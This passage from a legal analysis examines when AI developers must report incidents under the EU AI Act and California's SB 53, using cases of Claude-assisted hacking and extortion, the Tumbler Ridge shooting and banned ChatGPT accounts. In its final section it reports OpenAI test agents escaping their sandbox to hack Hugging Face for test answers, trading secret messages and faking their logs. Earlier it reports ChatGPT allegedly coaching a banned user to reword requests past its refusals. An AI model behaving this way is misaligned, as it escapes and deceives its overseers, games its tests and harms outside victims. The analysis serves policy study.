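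**A breach that disrupts critical infrastructure.** Nothing suggests that GTG-1002 caused such a disruption, but the group could hypothetically have used Claude to wipe the computers that control a European regional grid, leaving a million people without power for three days. If engineers restored everything from backups, the blackout itself would not require a report under the strictest reading. If the attack destroyed equipment that would take years to replace, it would require a report within two days under every reading. In either case, if a patient at home died because a ventilator lost power, the death would require a report within ten days.

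Victims sometimes cause the disruption themselves, for example when a hospital disconnects its network to get an intruder out. The Act covers indirect harm, so the provider couldn't dismiss the disruption merely because the hospital chose to disconnect. But the network usually comes back, so this disruption too is usually reversible.

### Whether Anthropic told the AI Office

No report to the AI Office about GTG-1002 is publicly known. Anthropic said it notified "relevant authorities", which could mean police, intelligence agencies or cybersecurity agencies in any of the countries involved. It has not said whether these included the AI Office, and the Commission does not appear to have confirmed a filing.

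This is weak evidence that Anthropic filed nothing, because the Act protects the confidentiality of what providers send. The Commission did confirm OpenAI's report on the German wiki, but it would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. That case also concerned the conduct of OpenAI's own agents, so other companies can learn little from it about how the AI Office treats crimes that customers commit with a model.

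A November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, found no public information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's detailed public accounts of misuse describe much of what the hackers did, but the public knows almost nothing about how the company decided whether the law required a report.

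### What "foiled" means in law

News reports often describe a campaign like this as disrupted or foiled, which is accurate for targets the hackers had not yet reached but not for organisations whose data they stole before the ban. Under each of these laws, a company that had a duty to report still has it after stopping the user.

Acting quickly can still affect whether a reporting duty arises. On the narrow reading of the state laws, a developer that stops an unsupervised attack after $400 million in losses may not have to report it, while one that stops it after $1.1 billion must. EU law has no cumulative threshold, so one death triggers the duty even if the provider prevented a hundred others.

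A ban cuts off the hackers' access to Claude, but they keep the stolen files and passwords, along with any hidden accounts they created inside a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had given other teams its access to victims' networks for longer operations. Those teams might never need an AI model, in which case Anthropic would not be able to see what they did.

If one of those teams sabotaged a European power station in 2027, Claude's part in the original break-in could still count as an indirect cause under the draft guidance's test, because the sabotage might not have happened in the same form without it. Anthropic would then have to consider filing a report about accounts it had closed two years earlier. California's law is less likely to apply. It requires the damage to arise from a single incident in which the model itself acts without meaningful oversight, and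 sabotage that people carry out years later looks like a separate incident.

The Code's definition of a "resolved" incident also requires more than a ban. The signatory must have taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks connected with the model. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks, which would count towards assessing and reducing the risks. Helping victims find and remove the access the hackers left behind would count towards repairing the harm. Until an incident is resolved, a signatory that has reported it must update the AI Office at least every four weeks.

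## Case: a criminal uses an AI model to steal data and demand ransom

The financial harm from extortion is easier to estimate than the harm from espionage, because the criminal demands a specific sum. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their files and threaten to publish them. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen files included patient records, Social Security numbers, bank details and documents covered by US arms-export controls.

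The criminal threatened to expose the stolen data rather than encrypting the victims' files, the usual ransomware tactic. Claude analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that appeared when the victims' machines started up. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier and another detection method for this kind of activity, and shared technical traces of the attacks with "key partners". It did not say whether any victim paid.

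Anthropic published its account in August 2025, the month the EU's reporting duty began and about four months before California's did. If the same thing happened now, harm would certainly have occurred, but it would fall far short of a catastrophe.

### How far the damage falls short

A $500,000 ransom from each of the 17 victims would total $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion in property damage or loss that the state laws require. Doubling every demand to allow for the few above $500,000 would bring the total to $17 million. Another group that Anthropic caught in 2026, GTG-50020, hoped to get up to $2.5 million for one victim's data. It would take more than 400 payments of that size to pass the threshold.

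The victims may have lost more or less than the $8.5 million demanded. Ignoring a demand costs nothing in itself, and victims who pay often bargain first. But a victim that refuses still has to pay for investigators, lawyers, new systems and letters to everyone in the stolen files, and may face fines and lawsuits. The criminal relied on this. In a ransom note that Anthropic simulated to show what Claude produced, the demand is a fraction of what the company stands to lose from cancelled contracts, penalties and litigation.

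To lose $1 billion in total, GTG-2002's victims would have to lose an average of about $59 million each, nearly 120 times the $500,000 demand. Cyberattacks can cause losses that large. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, put the cost of the 2024 attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare at about $3.1 billion for that year, roughly 140 times the $22 million ransom it paid. But that attack shut down a system that handled a large share of American medical claims, while GTG-2002 left its victims' files in place. Most of UnitedHealth's costs also came from responding to the attack and from lost business, and it is doubtful that either is "damage to, or loss of, property". A ransom payment fits those words much better, since SB 53 counts intangible property, which presumably includes Bitcoin.

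The wide reading requires a catastrophic risk but not catastrophic harm, so the developer has slightly more to consider. Another of Anthropic's simulated documents lists what the criminal could do with the access Claude had gained to one victim, including destroying its backups and encrypting its whole network. Doing that to an ambulance dispatch centre could kill people. But the developer would still need some evidence of a material risk of more than 50 casualties from an attack on a single victim, and nothing published about this campaign suggests such a risk.

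The state laws' list of crimes includes extortion and theft, but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic says people in the 2026 operations still decided how to make money from what the model stole, so the theft may meet that test more easily than the extortion.

### What counts as a single incident

The state laws count only damage from "a single incident" but do not define the phrase. Adding up the 17 victims' losses assumes that the whole campaign was one incident. This assumption does not change the result for GTG-2002, but for a larger campaign it could determine whether the developer has to report.

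There is a reasonable argument for treating a campaign as one incident. One person ran GTG-2002 with one model, and gave Claude Code a persistent file of instructions to follow for each victim. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which the European Commission reproduces in its draft guidance, includes a "series of events". Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, according to AGORA's copy of the law. A government would presumably want to know about a thousand linked thefts as much as about one very large theft.

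The drafting history, however, suggests that the attacks were separate incidents. Lawmakers cut "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed. Those words describe GTG-2002 well, and a court would be reluctant to read them back into the law. The facts also suggest separate incidents, since each victim had its own break-in, ransom note and deadline. A simulated summary of the criminal's instructions includes moving on to the next victim after finishing with the previous one.

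Insurance law offers a comparison for how to count incidents, because many policies pay up to a limit for each "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, New York juries found that the destruction of the World Trade Center was one occurrence under some insurers' policies and two under others'. Many American courts settle such disputes by asking whether the losses had one immediate cause. Courts need not use that test for SB 53, but it would give sensible results. Seventeen break-ins would count as 17 incidents, and a single break-in at a supplier would count as one, even if it harmed many of the supplier's customers.

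Supplier breaches are therefore the most likely way for a data theft to reach $1 billion. In September 2026, Anthropic described operations by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. In one, a suspected affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A breach of another provider affected thousands of customer organisations. Anthropic published no estimate of the losses.

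The May 2026 attack on Canvas, an online learning platform, shows how far such a breach can spread, although nobody has confirmed that an AI model was involved. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported a threat to leak data on 275 million students and faculty at nearly 9,000 institutions. The attack may have been more than one incident, because the law firm Reed Smith (2026) counts two separate breaches of Canvas that month.

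| Attack | Organisations affected | Average loss needed to reach $1 billion | One incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | At least 17 | About $59 million | Probably not |
| Software provider breached by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | About 200 | $5 million | Probably |
| Canvas (no confirmed AI role) | Nearly 9,000 | About $111,000 | Arguable, with two breaches |

An attack with many victims can still fall short of an average of $111,000 each, because each victim may lose very little. *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (Scroxton, 2026) reported effects at more than 150 British institutions, with apparently limited harm. Multiplying the number of victims by the ransom also gives the wrong total when a supplier pays once for everyone. *Canvas (Instructure) Pays Ransom to ShinyHunters* (Lawyer, Copeland and colleagues, 2026) reported that Canvas's owner, Instructure,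 agreed to pay an undisclosed sum in a deal that allegedly covers all its affected customers.

### Whether the theft is a serious incident in the EU

In the EU, harm to one victim can be enough to require a report. On the same assumptions as for GTG-1002, the provider must report a campaign like this within five days if a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable by itself. If only the Act's four harms are reportable, whether the provider must report depends on what the theft did to particular people and organisations.

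Copying a hospital's files does not injure its patients. A ransom note on every screen might injure them if staff shut down the machines and a patient was treated too late. Blackmail could also harm them. Claude's plans for profiting from GTG-2002's victims included extorting people whose details were in the stolen files. In Finland in 2020, an extortionist who had patient notes from the Vastaamo psychotherapy clinics demanded money from patients directly. If such a threat left one patient too ill to manage daily life, the harm would meet the Commission's draft threshold for serious psychological illness.

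An unpaid ransom demand does no harm to property. A payment is harder to classify because the European Commission's main draft test is hard to apply to money. But whether the loss is permanent and how it affects livelihoods also matter, and victims rarely recover a Bitcoin payment. Losing $500,000 could close a small religious charity but would hardly affect a bank, so the same ransom might be serious harm only to the charity.

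The draft requires interference with fundamental rights to be on a large scale. Anthropic mentioned thousands of individual records in GTG-2002, which may be too few. The 2026 thefts were much bigger. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records from one technology provider. One French-speaking operator ran a shop for stolen card details and a searchable collection of French data that included about 400,000 telecom records with bank account numbers. If that operator is based in the EU, the GDPR very probably applies to them directly, which would remove the main obstacle to treating data theft as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

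### What the provider would have to learn from victims

Anthropic could see the commands Claude ran and much of what it copied. To judge whether it had to report, it would also need to find out from each organisation:

- whether the intruder really got in, since 17 is a count of organisations "potentially" affected;
- whether the organisation paid, and what else it lost;
- whether any service stopped, and whether anyone came to harm as a result;
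- how many people's data the thief took, and how many of them live in the EU;
- whether the intruder came in directly or through a supplier that other victims share.

The criminals' own numbers are a poor substitute because they can be too high. *Who is ShinyHunters?* (Folgner, 2026) recounts how the security researcher Troy Hunt first found 24.9 million email addresses in data stolen from the clothing company Carhartt, then only 12.9 million after removing test data and duplicates. Victims' first accounts can understate the theft. Reed Smith warned institutions using Canvas that such investigations often find more categories of stolen data over time.

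Victims may also be unwilling to answer. A company expecting lawsuits has little reason to tell an AI developer what it paid, especially if it might sue that developer. Sometimes the developer must first work out who the victim is. In 2026, several attackers used Claude through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the attacks look like the customers' own activity. But Anthropic engaged with victims and government authorities over the ShinyHunters cases, so it may know more about those losses than it has published.

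### What victims must report themselves

Many victims have reporting duties of their own, which apply whether or not a criminal used AI. The main ones are:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
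| NIS2 | Operators of essential and other important services, for significant incidents | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Healthcare providers and insurers | Patients and the federal health department | 60 days at most for breaches affecting 500 or more people |
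| US securities rules | Listed companies | Public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after finding the incident material |
| US critical infrastructure law of 2022 | Operators that the implementing rule covers | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment, once the rule applies |

Every US state also has its own breach notification law. A breach at a supplier can create duties for both the supplier and its customers. Dataminr, which sells risk alerts, advised health organisations using Canvas to check whether HIPAA's notification rule applied to them.

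Early reports tend to contain little information. When ShinyHunters claimed to have taken about 284 million patient-related records from the drug distributor McKesson, the company's SEC filing gave the date of discovery, 25 August 2026, and described the investigation as in its early stages. Folgner notes that McKesson had not yet determined that the incident was material. Later reports can give a government much of the information that the AI provider lacks. A GDPR notice must cover the kinds of data, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the organisation's response. A final NIS2 report must describe the incident's severity and likely root cause.

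None of these laws specifically requires a report to say whether the attacker used an AI model, and the victim usually can't tell. GTG-2002 ran Claude Code on its own systems and used it to disguise malware as ordinary Microsoft tools. An investigator examining the victim's systems would find a stolen password, some odd programs and a large outgoing transfer, much as after an attack by a skilled person. A NIS2 report would therefore probably give the stolen password as the root cause.

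Cal OES, which receives SB 53 reports, can also know a good deal about an extortion campaign without knowing whether a frontier model contributed to it. Its cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, issued a bulletin on the Canvas attack, *ShinyHunters Compromise of Canvas LMS* (2026), which describes how the group repeatedly attacks suppliers to reach thousands of their customers.

Victims' reports also go to different authorities, sometimes in different countries, and no victim knows who the others are. Anthropic could see that one criminal was behind all 17 attacks. A victim's report doesn't relieve the developer of its own duty under SB 53, because the Act's duties apply in addition to those in other laws. But when the losses are as small as those GTG-2002 caused, the developer probably has no such duty, and the state frontier laws don't require it to disclose that the attacks are connected.

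## Case: accounts are banned, and one banned user later kills

Most banned accounts have nothing to do with extortion or espionage. Anthropic (2026) reports closing 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it closed in the second half of 2025. The grounds include breaking the usage policy or terms of service and using Claude from an unsupported country. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many of these users wanted to hurt someone, and the increase could reflect stricter enforcement as easily as worse behaviour. Banned users filed about 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, roughly one in ten, but most never appealed, so this isn't the error rate for all bans.

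OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government requests for user data and for the reports of child sexual abuse material that OpenAI filed (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but no total for closed accounts. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company can also warn users or limit their access instead of banning them, depending on factors that include severity and repeat violations.

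The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law on online services, requires companies to publish counts of the restrictions they impose on users in the EU. But OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts each measure separately when it takes several over one piece of content, and that it includes warnings in its count of service suspensions. The counts don't show how many people OpenAI banned or what any of them was doing.

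A ban by itself is not reportable under the AI Act or any of the three state laws. The reporting duties depend on what the misuse led to or, under one provision of the state laws, on whether the model deceived its developer. Until someone is hurt, the reason for the ban makes no difference, whether the user asked how to build a bomb or gave a false address.

The ban does matter as evidence, because it shows that by a certain date the company had looked at the account and found something wrong with it. If the user later commits a crime, the company would have difficulty claiming that it had never heard of them.

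### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The user had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reported that a group of employees debated whether to tell the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account.

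On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police figures of eight people killed and about 25 injured.

OpenAI gave its explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had found the account and that human reviewers had then considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has also cited users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

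That standard was hard to meet from a chat log alone, because people who mean to kill don't necessarily tell a chatbot where and when. O'Leary more or less conceded this. Under the revised criteria, a conversation can justify a referral even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. Some of the revision seems to predate the shooting, because O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

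Press accounts sometimes attribute more to OpenAI than it admitted. *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) says OpenAI admitted that the attacker discussed the attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary admitted only a breach of the usage policy in the letter. This difference matters for the EU's causation test.

The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found her second account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

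### What changed afterwards

O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT will tell anyone about past mass attacks, even if the details are available elsewhere online. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT would also limit the practical information about weapons it gives users under 18. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after ChatGPT ends several of these conversations.

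Canadian authorities vowed to make technology companies report threats that develop on their platforms. In March, British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest that will examine AI's role, the source of the guns and the state of rural mental health care, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province sued OpenAI in California in September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the attorney general's complaint that the company would not give the province the attacker's conversations.

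The province's privacy commissioner has also been unable to get the information it requested from OpenAI. According to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the office asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June when OpenAI did not comply, and issued an order in September, which OpenAI is now challenging in court.

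### Whether the model "indirectly" led to the deaths

Suppose the same events had happened in a town in the EU, with the AI Act fully in force. (Whether deaths in Canada could count is unsettled.) One death is enough under Article 3(49), so whether the killings count as a serious incident depends only on whether the model directly or indirectly led to them.

Much of the anger at OpenAI is about a manager's decision not to call the police, which is probably irrelevant to whether OpenAI had to file a report under these laws. The harm must follow from an incident or malfunction of the AI system, and that decision is hard to describe as either. If ChatGPT contributed nothing to the attack, OpenAI could have been badly wrong in June 2025 and still have had nothing to report.

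Suppose a user only describes his fantasies about a shooting. The model declines to join in and suggests a crisis line, and eight months later he carries out a shooting. The attack would very likely have happened in the same way without the model. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the model is not a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred anyway, so it is not a cause here, although the company's transcript contained a warning sign.

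The case is different if the model helped the user plan the attack. Mother Jones describes the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, which the local television station WCTV obtained from prosecutors. He had asked when the student union was busiest. About three minutes before the first shots, he asked how to ready his gun to fire, and ChatGPT told him. Without that answer, the attack would probably have started later or gone differently, even if he had worked it out himself, and such a change is enough under the draft's wording. OpenAI has said of another attack, a 2025 explosion in Las Vegas, that ChatGPT's answers were already public on the internet, but that is no defence under Article 3(49).

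The hard cases are conversations in which the model offers a lot of sympathy but no facts. Andrea Ringrose, a Vancouver threat assessment specialist whom Mother Jones interviewed, uses the term "facilitated fixation" for this pattern, in which vulnerable people look for validation and the chatbot is always there to provide it. Another practitioner cautioned that such cases don't prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives. That's fair, but the AI Act doesn't require the model to be the only cause. A provider would have to decide whether the attack would have happened without months of encouragement, and I doubt anyone can judge that confidently from a transcript.

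Judging by the June 2025 account alone, Tumbler Ridge looks like a case in which the user only described violence, but the second account may change that. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, summarised a later Mother Jones investigation by Mark Follman. According to Follman, the attacker told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained what had triggered it and advised presenting violent requests as fiction or hypotheticals. It sometimes refused, but she got past the refusals by rewording her requests. The conversations covered weapons and likely casualties, and on the day of the attack they turned to when school shootings happen. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, relayed a further allegation in November, that ChatGPT had advised her on assembling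 and using 3D-printed weapons accessories.

These are still allegations. Follman says he reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history, but The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that his article doesn't describe its sources. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

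If the account is broadly right, OpenAI would probably have had to report the deaths in the EU. Advice on timing or equipment could easily have affected when or how the attack happened, and a signatory to the Code of Practice needs only to suspect a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The coaching on how to avoid detection strengthens the case for reporting, because a model that teaches a banned user to get round its own safeguards surely falls short of its documented performance, which counts as a malfunction under the draft. However, the attacker had a long history of disturbing behaviour and engaged heavily with violent material elsewhere online, so she might have done the same without ChatGPT.

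An earlier attack took place in Finland, inside the EU, so it would have raised no question of territory. In May 2025, a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school after using ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to court documents that CNN reported and Mother Jones cites. He made hundreds of queries, some about stabbing tactics and hiding evidence. The EU's reporting duty began less than three months later. If the same attack happened now and put one of the girls in hospital, a provider that had seen those queries would find it hard to argue that it had nothing to report.

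### Why the state laws would not require a report

California's SB 53 was already in force on the day of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the attack falls outside its definitions, which New York and Illinois also use. The casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The shooting killed eight people and injured about 25, a total of about 33 even if every injury was serious.

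Even on the wide reading, under which only the risk has to be catastrophic, this case does not qualify because the model did none of the things on the statutory list. Guns are not among the listed weapons, and the murders were not the unsupervised act of a model, because a person fired the gun. An armed attack on a school could arguably have foreseeably hurt more than 50 people, but the case would not qualify even if 60 had died.

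The allegation that ChatGPT coached the attacker on getting past its safeguards raises two other possible grounds for reporting, but both look weak. The first is loss of control, which probably does not cover a model that is still doing what its user asks. The second is deception of the developer. Advice on disguising requests undermines monitoring, but this ground also requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, and tips on rewording a request for violent fiction are not such evidence.

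New York's repealed definition of "safety incident" would probably not have covered the case either. A banned user opening a second account is a clear example of "unauthorized use", but the 2025 text also required evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", and a shooting by a person does not fit that term.

### How a death can reopen a closed case

Under EU law, a duty to report could still have arisen months after the June 2025 ban. When a killing makes the news, the provider may find the killer among its users, read the old conversations and come to suspect that its model contributed. The duty can arise at that point, and the time limit depends on when the provider became aware of the model's involvement.

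OpenAI has made this kind of search at least twice. It found the second Tumbler Ridge account after the attacker's name became public. After the Florida State shooting, it identified an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to the police. No AI law required either search, but a signatory to the Code has committed to reviewing police and media reports for signs of serious incidents, so it could not wait until someone contacted it.

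A provider can know that a banned user has killed someone without knowing that its model was involved. If it had only the June account, it might reasonably review it, conclude that ChatGPT had contributed nothing and close the case again. Discovering a second account would oblige it to investigate again. OpenAI had that second account in February 2026, so in an EU case it could hardly have claimed to learn of the account's contents from a magazine in September.

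For other providers, a newspaper might be the first source. Courts and police often withhold the names of young offenders, so a company has no name to search for. Business accounts are also harder to monitor. Mother Jones reports that more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under contracts that largely keep OpenAI from looking at the conversations. OpenAI reserves a right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source told the magazine that the company probably can't see when a user on such a plan starts planning violence.

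The state laws contain no comparable commitment to follow the news. Such a commitment would have made no difference here, because the case would not have been a reportable incident even if the developer had known everything about both accounts.

### A report to a regulator and a call to the police

A report to the AI Office or Cal OES differs from a police referral in nearly every important respect, but news coverage of Tumbler Ridge often treats "reporting" as one thing.

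| | Incident report to a regulator | Referral to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out how a model contributed to harm and whether its safeguards need to change | Stop a particular person |
| Threshold | Usually, harm that has already happened and meets the legal definition | At OpenAI, an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Recipient | The AI Office, Cal OES or another state's designated office | A police force that can reach the user or the likely victims |
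| Privacy cost | Often low, since the company can describe the event without naming the user | High, since the police need a name and usually the conversation |

Only a referral to police before the attack could have helped the people who died in Tumbler Ridge. The EU reporting duty would have arisen after the shooting, when a report might have protected others from the same failure. A police referral and an EU report do not replace each other. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police two days after the attack, but in an EU case it would still have had to tell the AI Office if it suspected that ChatGPT had contributed.

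It is far from certain that a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Mother Jones reports that local police already knew of worrying behaviour. They had gone to the house in 2023 after the attacker started a fire, and at one point they took guns from the home and later returned them, though these were not the guns used in the attack. A call from OpenAI might have prompted the police to act, or they might have filed it and done nothing more.

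Referrals also affect people who were never going to hurt anyone. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police have often reacted badly even to sound reports. He still thinks companies should be liable when their products encourage harm.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or roughly two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or country and no figure for an earlier quarter. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) also notes the lack of an earlier figure. Without knowing how many referrals led the police to a real threat, nobody can say whether OpenAI refers users too often or too seldom, though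 200 seems very few for a service with more than 800 million users. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027 and has promised to include relevant data.

In the EU, Article 18 of the DSA may require OpenAI to alert the police. It requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its DSA reports, but whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting is debatable. If it does, the threshold for reporting is lower than OpenAI's own, because the danger need not be imminent. If the June 2025 account had belonged to someone in the EU, the employees who wanted to alert the police could have cited Article 18.

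Threat assessment specialists favour a response between staying silent and sending the police. Their teams combine mental health and law enforcement expertise, and they gather information from schools, families and employers before deciding how to intervene. OpenAI now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, but its reviewers probably still know little about a user beyond the conversations. In Tumbler Ridge, nobody connected what the police knew about the fire and the guns with what OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios until after the shooting.

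## Case: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, so this was not misuse by a person. But the intrusion led a California official to say publicly whether a real event met SB 53's reporting threshold, which no official seems to have done for any case of misuse. The official's answer helps predict what a developer would have to report if a customer carried out the same attack.

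### The intrusion and the two disclosures

OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking skills. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to an environment that was meant to have no internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents got out and went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store the answers to the test.

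Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out without OpenAI's help, after they had taken more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It announced the attack on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents, which were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave a fuller account. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

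Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

### What Cal OES said

The California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told the committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

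These remarks are the closest to an official ruling on the definition, but they would carry limited weight in court. Snow made them at a hearing, and the agency does not appear to have published its reasons or said which part of the definition was not met. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who decides whether to seek a penalty, has announced an investigation into the hack and could take a different view. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings. The spokesperson's later statement is too general to show whether the agency reconsidered, since nobody argues that every security incident is reportable.

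No other authority seems to have ruled on the threshold. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists two more US proceedings, but neither requires a decision on whether OpenAI had to file a report with California. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

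### The provisions that require harm

OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and there is no sign that anyone did. The provision on stolen model weights also requires death or bodily injury, so it doesn't apply either. If lawmakers had not cut property damage from the loss-of-control provision in 2025, OpenAI might have had to report the incident because of the cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems.

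This attack comes closer than GTG-1002's to the definition of a catastrophic risk. The GTG-1002 hackers chose their targets and approved each major step, but here no person chose the target or approved anything. OpenAI's staff had started the test, but they did not connect it with the attack until days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. The incident therefore looks like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The agents were also evading their developer's control, and the statutory list includes both kinds of conduct.

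However, the damage was too small to require a report under the narrow reading of the law, in which the harm itself must be catastrophic. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, and nobody has published a figure anywhere near $1 billion.

On the wide reading, only the risk must be catastrophic, and the answer is less obvious. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who tampered with popular ones could do damage far beyond Hugging Face. The agents seem to have broken in only to get test answers, and nothing published shows that they altered a model. But a developer applying the wide reading would still have had to consider what else the agents could foreseeably have done with their access.

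Snow's statement fits either reading. The word "threshold" suggests an amount of harm, which favours the narrow reading. But the agency could have accepted the wide reading and concluded that this attack never posed a material risk of catastrophe.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The provision on models that deceive their developers was the most likely basis for a report because it doesn't require harm. Arnold and Llerena examined its elements in July and found each uncertain. METR's findings, published a month later, strengthen the case for a report.

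**Deceptive techniques.** The faked logs are strong evidence that the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena noted that public reporting did not show whether they had, and in July one could still argue that the agents had simply used every available means of solving the task. Developers rely on such logs to see what their agents have done, so falsifying them is a fairly direct way to subvert monitoring. The secret messages are weaker evidence, because agents could use a message board just to divide up work. None of this evidence shows what the agents "intended", if that word applies to them, but the statute refers to techniques and does not mention intent.

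**The exception for tests.** The statute's exception covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on a specific task in a controlled setting. Two press accounts describe the exception more broadly. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. A report that a model lied when its developer tempted it to lie would tell the state little, but the provision seems meant to capture surprises such as faked logs in a test of something else.

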